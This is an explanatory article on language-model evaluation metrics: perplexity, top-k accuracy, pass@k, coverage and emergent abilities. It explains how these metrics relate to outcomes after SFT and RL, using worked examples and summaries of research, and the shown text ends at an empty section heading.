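# Why perplexity and top-1 accuracy can misjudge what a base model will do after fine-tuning

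## What perplexity and top-1 accuracy measure, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which here means training it further on its own sampled answers and rewarding those that a check finds correct.

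A team may have two base models of the same size, built from different mixtures of data, and money to fine-tune only one. Or it may have a single base model and want to know whether it is worth fine-tuning for, say, competition mathematics. Fine-tuning every candidate would answer the question, but *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes the cost as prohibitive when there are many checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. Pretraining a very large model often takes months, so a team can face this choice several times during one run.

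The usual substitute is a score for how well the base model predicts the next token. Such scores take little compute, and they improve steadily as models grow, as does performance after fine-tuning. The link between the two is less certain among models of the same size. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which better next-token prediction did not ensure a better model after post-training.

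### Scores along a reference text

An evaluator can score a model without having it generate text, by feeding it a prompt and a reference answer and reading off the probability it gave to each reference token. This takes only one pass because the model returns its predictions for all positions at once, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself. Training also uses the correct preceding tokens, a method called teacher forcing.

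In an invented example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is "It is Canberra.", which is four tokens counting the full stop.

| Reference token | Probability | Model's most probable token | Rank of reference token | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | It | 1 | 0.693 |
| is | 0.80 | is | 1 | 0.223 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | Sydney (0.60) | 2 | 1.204 |
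| . | 0.90 | . | 1 | 0.105 |

Cross-entropy loss is the average of the last column, here 0.556. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss, here about 1.74. Lower is better. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains perplexity intuitively as the average number of words one would have to draw at random from the model's predictions to get the right one. For the four tokens above, the expected numbers of draws are 2, 1.25, 3.33 and 1.11, and their geometric mean is 1.74. A model that gave every reference token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

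Two models' perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and both models split that text into tokens in the same way. A model that splits words into more pieces averages its loss over more positions. Neither model should have been trained on the text, since memorised passages can bring perplexity close to 1. Biderman and colleagues recommend measures that don't depend on tokenization, such as bits per byte, which is the total loss converted to base 2 and divided by the length of the text in bytes.

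Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the reference token. They match at three of the four positions here, so top-1 accuracy is 75%. When the model misses, the probability it gave the reference token doesn't affect the score. If "Canberra" had received a probability of 0.0003 instead of 0.30, top-1 accuracy would still be 75%, but perplexity would have risen to nearly 10.

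A token's rank is its position when all tokens are sorted from most to least probable; "Canberra" has rank 2. Top-k membership means that the reference token is among the k most probable tokens. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) writes the set of those k tokens at position t as C_k(p_t), where p_t is the model's distribution. In the example, the reference token is in C_2 at all four positions, so top-2 accuracy is 100%. These quantities come from the same pass as the loss, with no extra computation needed beyond it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) computes all of them on expert-written solutions, because a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when the solution is supplied.

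### Scores from generated answers

When generating text, a model adds each new token to the input for the next prediction. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so barring technical noise, it always produces the same answer, which in this example is "It is Sydney." Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so after "It is" it produces "Canberra" three times in ten. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw.

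Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference. Under greedy decoding, it scores 0 in the example. An evaluator can determine this without generating an answer by checking whether every reference token is the model's first choice, since a single miss makes the greedy output differ from the reference. Exact match under greedy decoding therefore requires 100% top-1 accuracy over the whole answer, which becomes harder as answers get longer. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate that with a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is just over 86%.

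They then argue that this shows less than it seems to. A model that predicts nearly every step well may still fail to carry the steps out in sequence, though an outside procedure that checks for errors and backtracks might recover the right answer. But scoring along a reference can also overstate a model's ability. Their example is a graph in which several paths lead outward from a central point, and the task is to write out the one path that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is hard to choose. Once the reference reveals it, the model can copy each later step from the list of connections in the prompt. On a path of ten steps, a model that guessed the first step and copied the rest would have a top-1 accuracy of at least 90%.

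Another score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A checker determines which answers are correct, and it may accept "Canberra" on its own or in a full sentence. The exact reference sentence has a probability of only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.108, but suppose that 30% of the model's sampled answers name Canberra in some wording. Then pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, even though greedy decoding always gives a wrong answer.

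Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted this measure because a program can be correct without resembling the reference program. They run each sample against a set of tests. To estimate pass@k, they draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct program. Three of their illustrative problems had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for Codex, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code. Even the 0.005 rate gives a pass@100 of about 0.39 if the draws are independent. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, and higher temperatures suit larger k because varied attempts help more when only one has to succeed.

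### How SFT and RL move probability

A model assigns each possible token an unbounded score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. SFT minimises cross-entropy loss on the example answers. At each position, a training step raises the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

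In the example, let "Melbourne" hold the remaining 0.10 beside "Sydney" at 0.60 and "Canberra" at 0.30. A step of size 1 adds 0.7 to the logit of "Canberra" and takes 0.6 from "Sydney" and 0.1 from "Melbourne". The new probabilities are about 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09, with "Canberra" now first. Had it started at 0.0001, the same step would have lifted it only to about 0.0005. (Real training adjusts weights that all predictions share, so no token moves in isolation like this.)

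The cross-entropy loss has no term that preserves the probability of tokens other than the observed one. Wang and colleagues stress that training shifts probability onto that token even where the base model gave several continuations about the same probability, and that those alternatives can vanish. SFT can thus make a model more accurate on a single attempt while leaving fewer good answers to find over many attempts.

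RL uses much the same update as SFT, but on answers the model generates itself. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the common algorithms to a short loop: sample several answers to a question, label each as correct or not, give each a weight that depends on the labels, and take a supervised step on the answers with those weights. The simplest version, which gives correct answers weight 1 and the rest weight 0, maximises the average probability of a correct answer. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a special case of the RL update in which the answers come from a fixed dataset and every target token has weight 1.

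The change of text matters a great deal for unlikely answers. Suppose each whole answer has its own logit, and p is the probability of a correct answer. SFT raises that answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p, while the simplest RL raises it on average in proportion to p(1 − p). At p = 0.30, these factors are 0.70 and 0.21. At p = 0.0001, they are 0.9999 and 0.0001. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, divides the update by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the idealised case, this makes the factor √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 at p = 0.30 and 0.01 at p = 0.0001. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the logarithm of the success rate, which restores the factor 1 − p in the limit of unlimited sampling.

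None of these rescalings helps when every sample is wrong. With eight samples per question and a success rate of 0.0001, more than 99.9% of the groups contain no correct answer, so they provide no signal towards one. Davis and Recht state that these algorithms cannot make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. In SFT the engineer produces the correct answers, and *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes that the dataset alone determines which answers the training covers.

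Some RL algorithms also penalise wrong answers. According to *SPS* (2026), penalties on unlikely answers concentrate probability on whichever answer is already the most likely. In the Australian example, one step of size 1 against "Melbourne" lowers its logit by 0.9 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. As a result, "Sydney", which is also wrong, rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, and the correct answer, "Canberra", falls from 0.30 to 0.26.

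*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) reports that SFT altered many more next-token distributions than RL, which left most of them almost unchanged.

### Three questions and one hypothesis

Discussions of base models often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Which model will be best after fine-tuning can depend on the fine-tuning data, method and budget as well as on the models. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a comparison, predicting which model in each pair will perform better. A predictor can rank the models correctly even if all of them are poor at the task before fine-tuning. The best model afterward may even be one that could not do the task at all before but learned it quickly from the examples.

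A sensible test of whether a model already has an ability before further training is whether it gives right answers clearly more probability than chance would. Chance alone can produce high scores on some measures. Wang and colleagues observe that when the next token is one digit of a random number, models spread their probability almost evenly over the ten digits, so the correct digit is in the top ten even if the model knows nothing about the number. On a question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. A correct answer in the top k, or a high pass@k, is therefore evidence of an ability only when there are many plausible wrong answers.

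A prompt or greedy decoding may also fail to bring out a model's ability, sometimes only because of the format. Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, an open model, scored 50% on a set of science questions with one common prompt style and 72% with another. The imaginary model above fails under greedy decoding but gives the right capital in three samples out of ten. Whether it "has" the fact depends partly on the definition, but its greedy score of 0 is a poor guide to what a little training would do.

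One possible explanation is the candidate-set hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning can promote the right token as long as the base model keeps it among the likely ones, even if another token ranks first.

"Likely" still needs a numerical definition. It might mean ranking in the top 2 or the top 50, or it might mean a minimum probability for the whole answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues take the last approach with coverage, which is roughly the share of good answers likely enough to appear in a fixed number of samples. The update rules also give a reason to expect the hypothesis to constrain RL more than SFT. RL has to find a right answer before it can reinforce it, whereas SFT can keep raising the probability of a low-ranked token as long as the examples contain it.

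## How loss, top-1 accuracy and top-k membership can disagree

A single wrong token can ruin a long answer, though most of the others could change without harm. In a mathematical solution, writing a minus sign instead of a plus may spoil the result, but writing "hence" instead of "so" makes no difference. Perplexity and top-1 accuracy give every token equal weight, so a model can do well on both and still be very unlikely to produce a right answer.

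### A worked example

Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens. One token determines whether the answer succeeds, and the other 99 have harmless synonyms. Both of the invented models below assign the highest probability to a wrong token, the "rival", at the deciding position.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 89 harmless tokens, each | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Probability of 10 more harmless tokens, each | 0.95 | 0.4 (synonym: 0.5) |
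| Probability of the deciding token | 0.0005 (rival: 0.9) | 0.2 (rival: 0.5) |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.127 | 0.252 |
| Perplexity | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 99% | 89% |
| Share of samples that succeed | 0.05% | 20% |

A's loss is (99 × 0.0513 + 7.601)/100, and B's is (89 × 0.1625 + 10 × 0.916 + 1.609)/100. A has lower perplexity and higher top-1 accuracy, and is about 280,000 times as likely as B to reproduce the reference word for word. But a sample succeeds whenever it contains the deciding token, whichever synonyms surround it. If the choice of synonyms doesn't affect the deciding token, a sample from B succeeds 400 times as often as one from A. Greedy decoding doesn't distinguish the two models, because both always choose the rival token.

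A's lead depends on the reference. If other writers used the synonyms half the time, A's 0.95 probabilities would give it a high loss wherever a synonym appeared, and over many references B would have the lower loss at those positions. A keeps its lead only if the references usually use the wording A ranks first, which could happen if A was trained on more text in the same style.

Fine-tuning has to close the gap between the deciding token's log-probability and its rival's before the deciding token becomes the most probable one. The gap is ln(0.9/0.0005), or about 7.5, for A and ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.9, for B. Under the SFT update described earlier, a step of size 1 adds 0.8 to the logit of B's deciding token and subtracts 0.5 from its rival's, which is enough to reverse their order. A needs about five such steps. This difference is modest, and with enough training on the right examples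 A might become the better model.

The difference is much larger for RL. In the simplest version of RL, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 for B and 0.0005 for A. With eight samples per question, 83% of B's groups contain at least one success, compared with 0.4% of A's.

### What a token's rank leaves out

Top-k membership doesn't penalise a model for dividing its probability between two good words, but a token's rank sets only an upper limit on its probability. The tokens at ranks 1 to k are all at least as probable as the one at rank k, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the token at rank k has a probability of at most 1/k. A token with probability p therefore has a rank of at most 1/p, and a probability of 0.2 guarantees a place in the top 5. However, a token can also be in the top 5 with almost no probability. If the first token has all but a billionth of the probability, the second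 has at most a billionth.

In the example, A gives its deciding token a probability of 0.0005 and the rival token 0.9, which leaves 0.0995 for the rest of the vocabulary. If every other token gets less than 0.0005, the deciding token ranks second. If 198 other tokens each get slightly more than 0.0005, it ranks 200th. B's deciding token, at 0.2, ranks third if some other token has 0.25. Top-2 accuracy could therefore be 100% for A and 99% for B, which again favours the model that almost never succeeds.

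Probabilities also multiply along an answer. Suppose an answer has five deciding tokens, and a model gives each a probability of 0.2 once the earlier ones are correct. All five are in the top 5, but a sample gets them all right with probability 0.2⁵, or once in 3,125 samples on average. That is lower than A's success rate of one in 2,000.

This case would still be easy for SFT, because each example trains all five positions at once. One step of size 1 at each position would raise every token's probability above 0.4 and the joint success rate above 1 in 100. RL that rewards only a correct final answer gives no reward until one sample gets all five tokens right. A useful threshold for RL therefore has to apply to whole answers, as it does in the coverage theorems, and it can't be derived from the measured ranks of single tokens.

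### Why an average hides one bad token

The deciding token accounts for 60% of A's total loss, but A still has better perplexity than B. Over the 99 harmless positions, B's losses add up to 23.6 and A's to 5.1. That difference of 18.5 outweighs A's extra loss of 6.0 at the deciding position. A would still have the better perplexity if its probability for the deciding token fell to two in a billion.

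Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove an extreme version of this for a copying task, in which the model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to write the same bits again. They assume a standard text-generating transformer whose position encoding meets a condition that most current designs satisfy. If the model copies some string and all its continuations correctly and with complete certainty, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer.

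The proof changes one bit of the long string. An earlier theorem about such transformers implies that a single changed bit among N affects the output less and less as N grows, so at some length the model writes the original string and makes one mistake. The penalty for that mistake is finite because numerical safeguards keep the probability above zero, and dividing the penalty by N makes it negligible.

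Veličković and colleagues show that the same division also weakens training, because it shrinks the gradient of the averaged loss on the miscopied string towards zero. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one, using Google's Gemma 3 4B and a small transformer trained to copy. As the strings grew longer, the chance of correctly copying the string ending in a one fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings drew closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

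Averaging isn't the only cause they identify. Perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence, which they isolate in a yes-or-no task where a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability c and is right a share a of the time. The log-perplexity is then

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

Many combinations of accuracy a and confidence c give the same perplexity. A model that guesses at random (a = 0.5) with confidence 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.714. A model with confidence 0.9 needs 72% accuracy to match it, so at 70% accuracy its perplexity is worse than the random guesser's. Perplexity can also improve while accuracy falls. If a model with 90% accuracy raises its confidence from 0.6 to 0.8, its accuracy can drop to 77% and its perplexity will still be better than before.

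In this simple setting, perplexity will correctly rank all models that beat chance if each model's temperature is first adjusted so that c equals its accuracy. The adjustment doesn't change the chosen answers. But it requires knowing the model's accuracy on the kind of text in question, which the evaluator often doesn't know.

Veličković and colleagues compared perplexity with accuracy across about 50 checkpoints of a transformer learning parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The model was trained on strings of up to 16 bits. On new strings of those lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. Parity is an artificial task that transformers are known to generalize poorly on when inputs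 get longer, so the size of the reversal may not carry over to ordinary text. Still, the result suggests that perplexity is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

### Replacing the mean with the median

If a few tokens with very high loss distort the mean cross-entropy (CE), the median might be a better guide. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) tested this in two settings in *When Mean CE Fails*. They also tracked the 95th percentile, which only the worst 5% of tokens exceed.

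One experiment used distillation, which trains a "student" model to match the probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher had about 34 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The students had the same size and design, but some learned from only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 200 story continuations from each on a scale of 1 to 5.

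| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student with the worst mean loss wrote the best stories, according to the judge. Its lead over the all-token student was statistically significant, though its lead over the teacher was not. Across 15 checkpoints of these five models, the rank correlation with the judge's score was −0.19 for the mean and −0.91 for the median. (A good predictor is close to −1 here, because lower loss should go with higher scores.)

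The scores span a narrow range, and the way the stories were generated probably favoured the median. Guo and colleagues sampled only from each model's 40 most probable tokens, at a temperature below 1. Giving rare words far too little probability does a student little harm under those settings, but it greatly raises the student's mean loss on real stories.

Guo and colleagues also trained control models in the ordinary way, varying only the size and the learning rate. Over 18 such checkpoints, the mean had a rank correlation of −0.98 with the judge's score, and the median did no better. The mean and median agreed on which of two checkpoints was better in 96% of pairs, compared with 51% in the distillation family. They propose this agreement as an easy check. The mean is probably safe to use if the two rankings match, but the choice of summary needs some thought if they diverge.

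Their other experiment followed a model during SFT. They invented 120 facts, wrote each as 30 questions and answers, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 20 versions of each fact, keeping the other ten for testing. Between epochs 4 and 12 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the mean loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346, but accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%. Much of the worst loss came from fill-in-the-blank prompts, where the model ranked a question mark above the correct name. It could often still give the same fact when the question was worded differently.

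Across all 12 epochs, median loss correlated with the failure rate at 0.84, and mean loss at only 0.27. But mean and 95th-percentile loss were lowest at epoch 4, the most accurate checkpoint, while median loss was lowest at epoch 12. The median kept falling, from 0.00094 to 0.00010, long after typical tokens had stopped affecting the failure rate. A measure can track the general course of training well and still be a poor guide for choosing the final checkpoint. Neither experiment compares base models by how they perform after fine-tuning.

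The median would also wrongly rank model A above model B, since A's median loss is 0.05 and B's is 0.16. A's 95th percentile is lower too, because only one token in 100 goes wrong. The largest single loss does favour B, at 1.6 against A's 7.6. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses that maximum as a continuous counterpart of exact match. But the maximum doesn't depend on how much a token matters. If the reference contained one rare, harmless word to which B gave a probability of 0.0001, B's maximum would be 9.2, and A's would be lower.

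### How exact match can stay at zero while a model improves

Exact match has the opposite fault to an average, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a model gives every token of the reference the same probability p, a sample reproduces an answer of L tokens with probability p^L.

| Probability per token | Loss | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
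| 0.50 | 0.693 | 3.1% | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 33% | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 77% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 37% |

On the long answer, nearly all of the fall in loss happens while exact match is too low for an ordinary test to detect. A test with 1,000 questions would usually yield no correct answers at p = 0.90 and about six at p = 0.95. Under greedy decoding, the probability of B's deciding token could double from 0.2 to 0.4, and exact match would still be zero if the rival token's probability were 0.45.

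In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such small success rates by sampling until an answer passed, up to 100,000 times per question. If r answers pass in K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Small models that would have scored zero on a normal test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate improved steadily with model size. From their smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on programming problems to within 0.05%.

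Like pass@k, this method counts correct answers in any wording, and it also counts the same text split into different tokens. However, it takes a lot of compute and doesn't work where random guessing often succeeds, as on multiple-choice questions.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts the example of three-digit addition. A 6-billion-parameter model got 1% of sums right, a 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and a 175-billion-parameter model got 80%, while perplexity improved steadily. If each answer had three digits and the model got each one right independently, those scores would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, a much less dramatic rise.

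In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that this was the general explanation. They derived the p^L formula from a smoothly falling loss, then tested it on two arithmetic tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need correcting, the improvement looked gradual. With more test questions, even the small models had above-chance accuracy. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two measures, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice score.

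Critics questioned the replacement measure, edit distance. Berti and colleagues point out that if the right sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, the edit distance is only one token although the answer is off by 7,000. Partial credit can thus reward an output that looks right in places, much as top-1 accuracy rewards model A. Hu and colleagues objected that a smooth alternative doesn't explain why the score people care about jumps.

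A continuous score also has to account for the probability of the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how multiple-choice accuracy arises from token probabilities in five model families. For about 90% of the questions in one science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. That share fell to 40% when they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options. The wrong options also gain probability during training, and the right answer can become more likely while a wrong one remains more likely still. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities, didn't restore the correlation with compute.

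Some jumps persist under continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that accuracy on two sets of exam questions stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same point.

Zhao and colleagues found that repeated training runs can split into successes and failures. They took 80 copies of a small Qwen model, reset the last layers of each copy to different random values, and trained them on the same mix of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the others reached chance level or better. The copies still formed two distinct groups when compared by loss instead of accuracy. On this account, the chance of success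 changes smoothly with model size, but the results of any single run may still jump.

An average over many examples can hide such jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that splitting the loss by example reveals many sudden changes that don't show in the overall curve. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

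Evaluators have to judge how much an early rise in probability matters. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. Log-probability passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. Accuracy at that midpoint was typically between 0 and 15%, so Billa doesn't count the ability as acquired at that stage. But an evaluator choosing a model to fine-tune may want to detect that early stage.

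Measuring a single checkpoint can mislead, even with a continuous metric. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted checkpoints of the open model OLMo3-32B with a few sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by one whose answer broke the pattern. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, although the pretraining loss looked stable. The swings remained when they replaced accuracy with the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers.

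## Theory of how much probability the right answer must keep

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues work out how likely a right answer must be for best-of-N sampling to find it. This procedure, which is simpler than fine-tuning, draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward is only pass or fail, its success rate is pass@N, the probability that at least one of the N answers passes. Best-of-100 will usually find a right answer that the model gives once in 20 attempts, but will almost never find one that it gives once in a million.

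### The coverage profile

Let π be a distribution of answers that the model ought to be able to produce, such as the training data, and let π̂ be the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where x is a random prompt and y is a whole answer drawn from π. In words, it is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least N times too rare. Despite the name, a high value is bad.

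The KL divergence between the data and the model is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. It differs from the cross-entropy of whole answers only by a constant that depends on the data, so both rank models in the same order. The coverage profile instead measures the tail of the log-ratio's distribution, meaning how often the log-ratio reaches log N.

Two hypothetical models show how they can disagree. Suppose each prompt has a single right answer, which the data always gives. Model C gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on every prompt. Model D gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of prompts and one in a million on the other 10%.

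| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 2.30 | 1.38 |
| Cov_5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cov_20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| pass@1 | 10% | 90% |
| pass@50 | 99.5% | 90% |

D is much better if the model gets one attempt, and C is better if it gets 50. KL ranks D above C in both cases because it doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

A low KL does limit how bad coverage can be. For N above e, Chen and colleagues show that

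Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

This follows from the quantity log r − 1 + 1/r, where r is the ratio. The quantity is never negative, and its average over the data's answers is at most KL because the average of 1/r is at most 1. Wherever r is at least N, the quantity is at least log N − 1, or log(N/e). If that happened on too many answers, the average would exceed KL.

For model D at N = 20, the bound is 0.69 and the true value is 0.1. Other pairs of distributions come close to the bound, so no general argument can improve it much. The bound also implies that if the data is right reasonably often, reaching an error of ε takes about exp(KL/ε) samples. For an error of 10%, that is about 22,000 samples when the KL is 1 and more than 10⁴³ when it is 10.

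### Why KL grows with answer length and coverage need not

A KL of 10 isn't unusual for a long answer, because the KL of an answer is the sum of its tokens' contributions. An average gap of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that some growth in KL with answer length is unavoidable, even in a family of models with one adjustable parameter. For any rule that picks a model from n examples, there is a data distribution where the KL is at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%, where H is the answer length.

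Coverage can avoid this growth because it counts each missed answer once, however badly the model misses it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of a rare kind and the training set has 500 examples. The rare answer has a 61% chance of never appearing, in which case the model that best fits the examples gives it zero probability. KL is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 for any N of 2 or more.

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half the layers had two usable nodes, and the rule for choosing between them was too hard to learn from the available examples. In the last 1%, the path in the data was drawn at random from 16 valid ones. KL at the end of training grew in proportion to the number of layers, while Cov_16 settled at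 about the same level for all three lengths. A model that guessed at every hard choice would find the right path once in 16 attempts with 8 layers and once in 4,096 with 24. Its KL would rise with the number of layers, while the share of uncovered graphs would stay at 5%.

Their main theorem extends this to models that minimise cross-entropy loss on n examples. Up to constant factors, and with probability 1 − δ,

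Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) · [log 𝒩(ε)/n + ε] + [log 𝒩(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n,

for whichever ε gives the smallest value. Here 𝒩(α) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the family to within α in log-probability, and c is a constant. The answer length doesn't appear explicitly, and the first term shrinks as N grows.

The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. Each training answer to which a model gives 1/N of its true probability adds log N to the model's loss, compared with the true distribution. A model that did this to many answers would have a higher training loss than the true distribution, so it couldn't be the minimiser. But real training only approximates the minimiser. For one pass of plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, Chen and colleagues construct a case in which coverage depends on length again. Rescaling each gradient by its size removes that dependence.

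### From coverage to best-of-N

Suppose some source π_T always gives answers that pass a task's check. On a given prompt, let u be the share of its answers that the model makes at least M times too rare. The model gives each of the others more than 1/M of its probability under π_T, so one sample passes with a probability of at least (1 − u)/M. The chance that N samples all fail is at most (1 − (1 − u)/M)^N, which is in turn at most u + e^(−N/M). Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is at most

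Cov_M + e^(−N/M).

If Cov_20 is 5%, best-of-100 fails on at most 5.7% of prompts. Good coverage is sufficient in this sense. The paper's theorem also applies to graded rewards, and shows that 2M log(1/ε) samples are enough to come within Cov_M + ε of the source's reward.

For the other direction, suppose a task rewards only answers that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under π_T. If π_T gives such answers with probability q = Cov_2N, the model gives them with probability at most q/(2N). N samples then include one with probability at most q/2, so best-of-N falls short of π_T by at least half of Cov_2N.

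Good coverage is necessary only for a guarantee that holds for every task. The theorem shows that a model with poor coverage will fail on some task, but a particular task may still accept other answers that the model produces easily.

Training data usually contains some wrong answers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the data gives a correct response 10% of the time and Cov_(N/10) of the model relative to the data is ε. Best-of-N then has an error of about 10ε. The sampling budget N is divided by 10 because the correct answers, taken as a distribution of their own, are ten times as concentrated as they are in the data. The error is multiplied by 10 because the answers the model fails to cover might all be correct ones. If the model fails to cover 1% of the data's answers, that could be a tenth of all the correct ones. If the data were right only 0.1% of the time, the same 1% could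 include every correct answer, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

### An experiment in which KL improved and coverage got worse

In another path-finding experiment, Chen and colleagues built graphs with eight intermediate layers of four numbered nodes. Two of the layers had two usable nodes, one odd and one even, so each graph had four valid paths. In 90% of the graphs, the path in the data went through the node whose parity matched that of the layer's number at these two layers. In the other 10%, it went through the other node. The two types of graph could be told apart from the prompt, but only through a calculation over half the nodes that was too hard for the model to learn.

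They first trained a transformer on an even mix of these two types and a third, whose examples each followed a random valid path. They then trained it for 50,000 more steps on the 90/10 mix, recording KL, coverage and pass@N. KL fell throughout, but coverage improved at first and then got worse.

As a simplification, suppose the model has learned both rules but can't determine which applies. It might split its probability evenly between them or match the 90/10 frequencies.

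| | Even split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| pass@4 | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| pass@12 | 99.98% | 97.2% |

Minimising the loss pushes the model towards the 90/10 split, which makes the rarer rule harder to sample. The difference is negligible at 4 attempts but clear at 12. This fits the experiment, in which KL and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. Chen and colleagues didn't test the checkpoints with RL.

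### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

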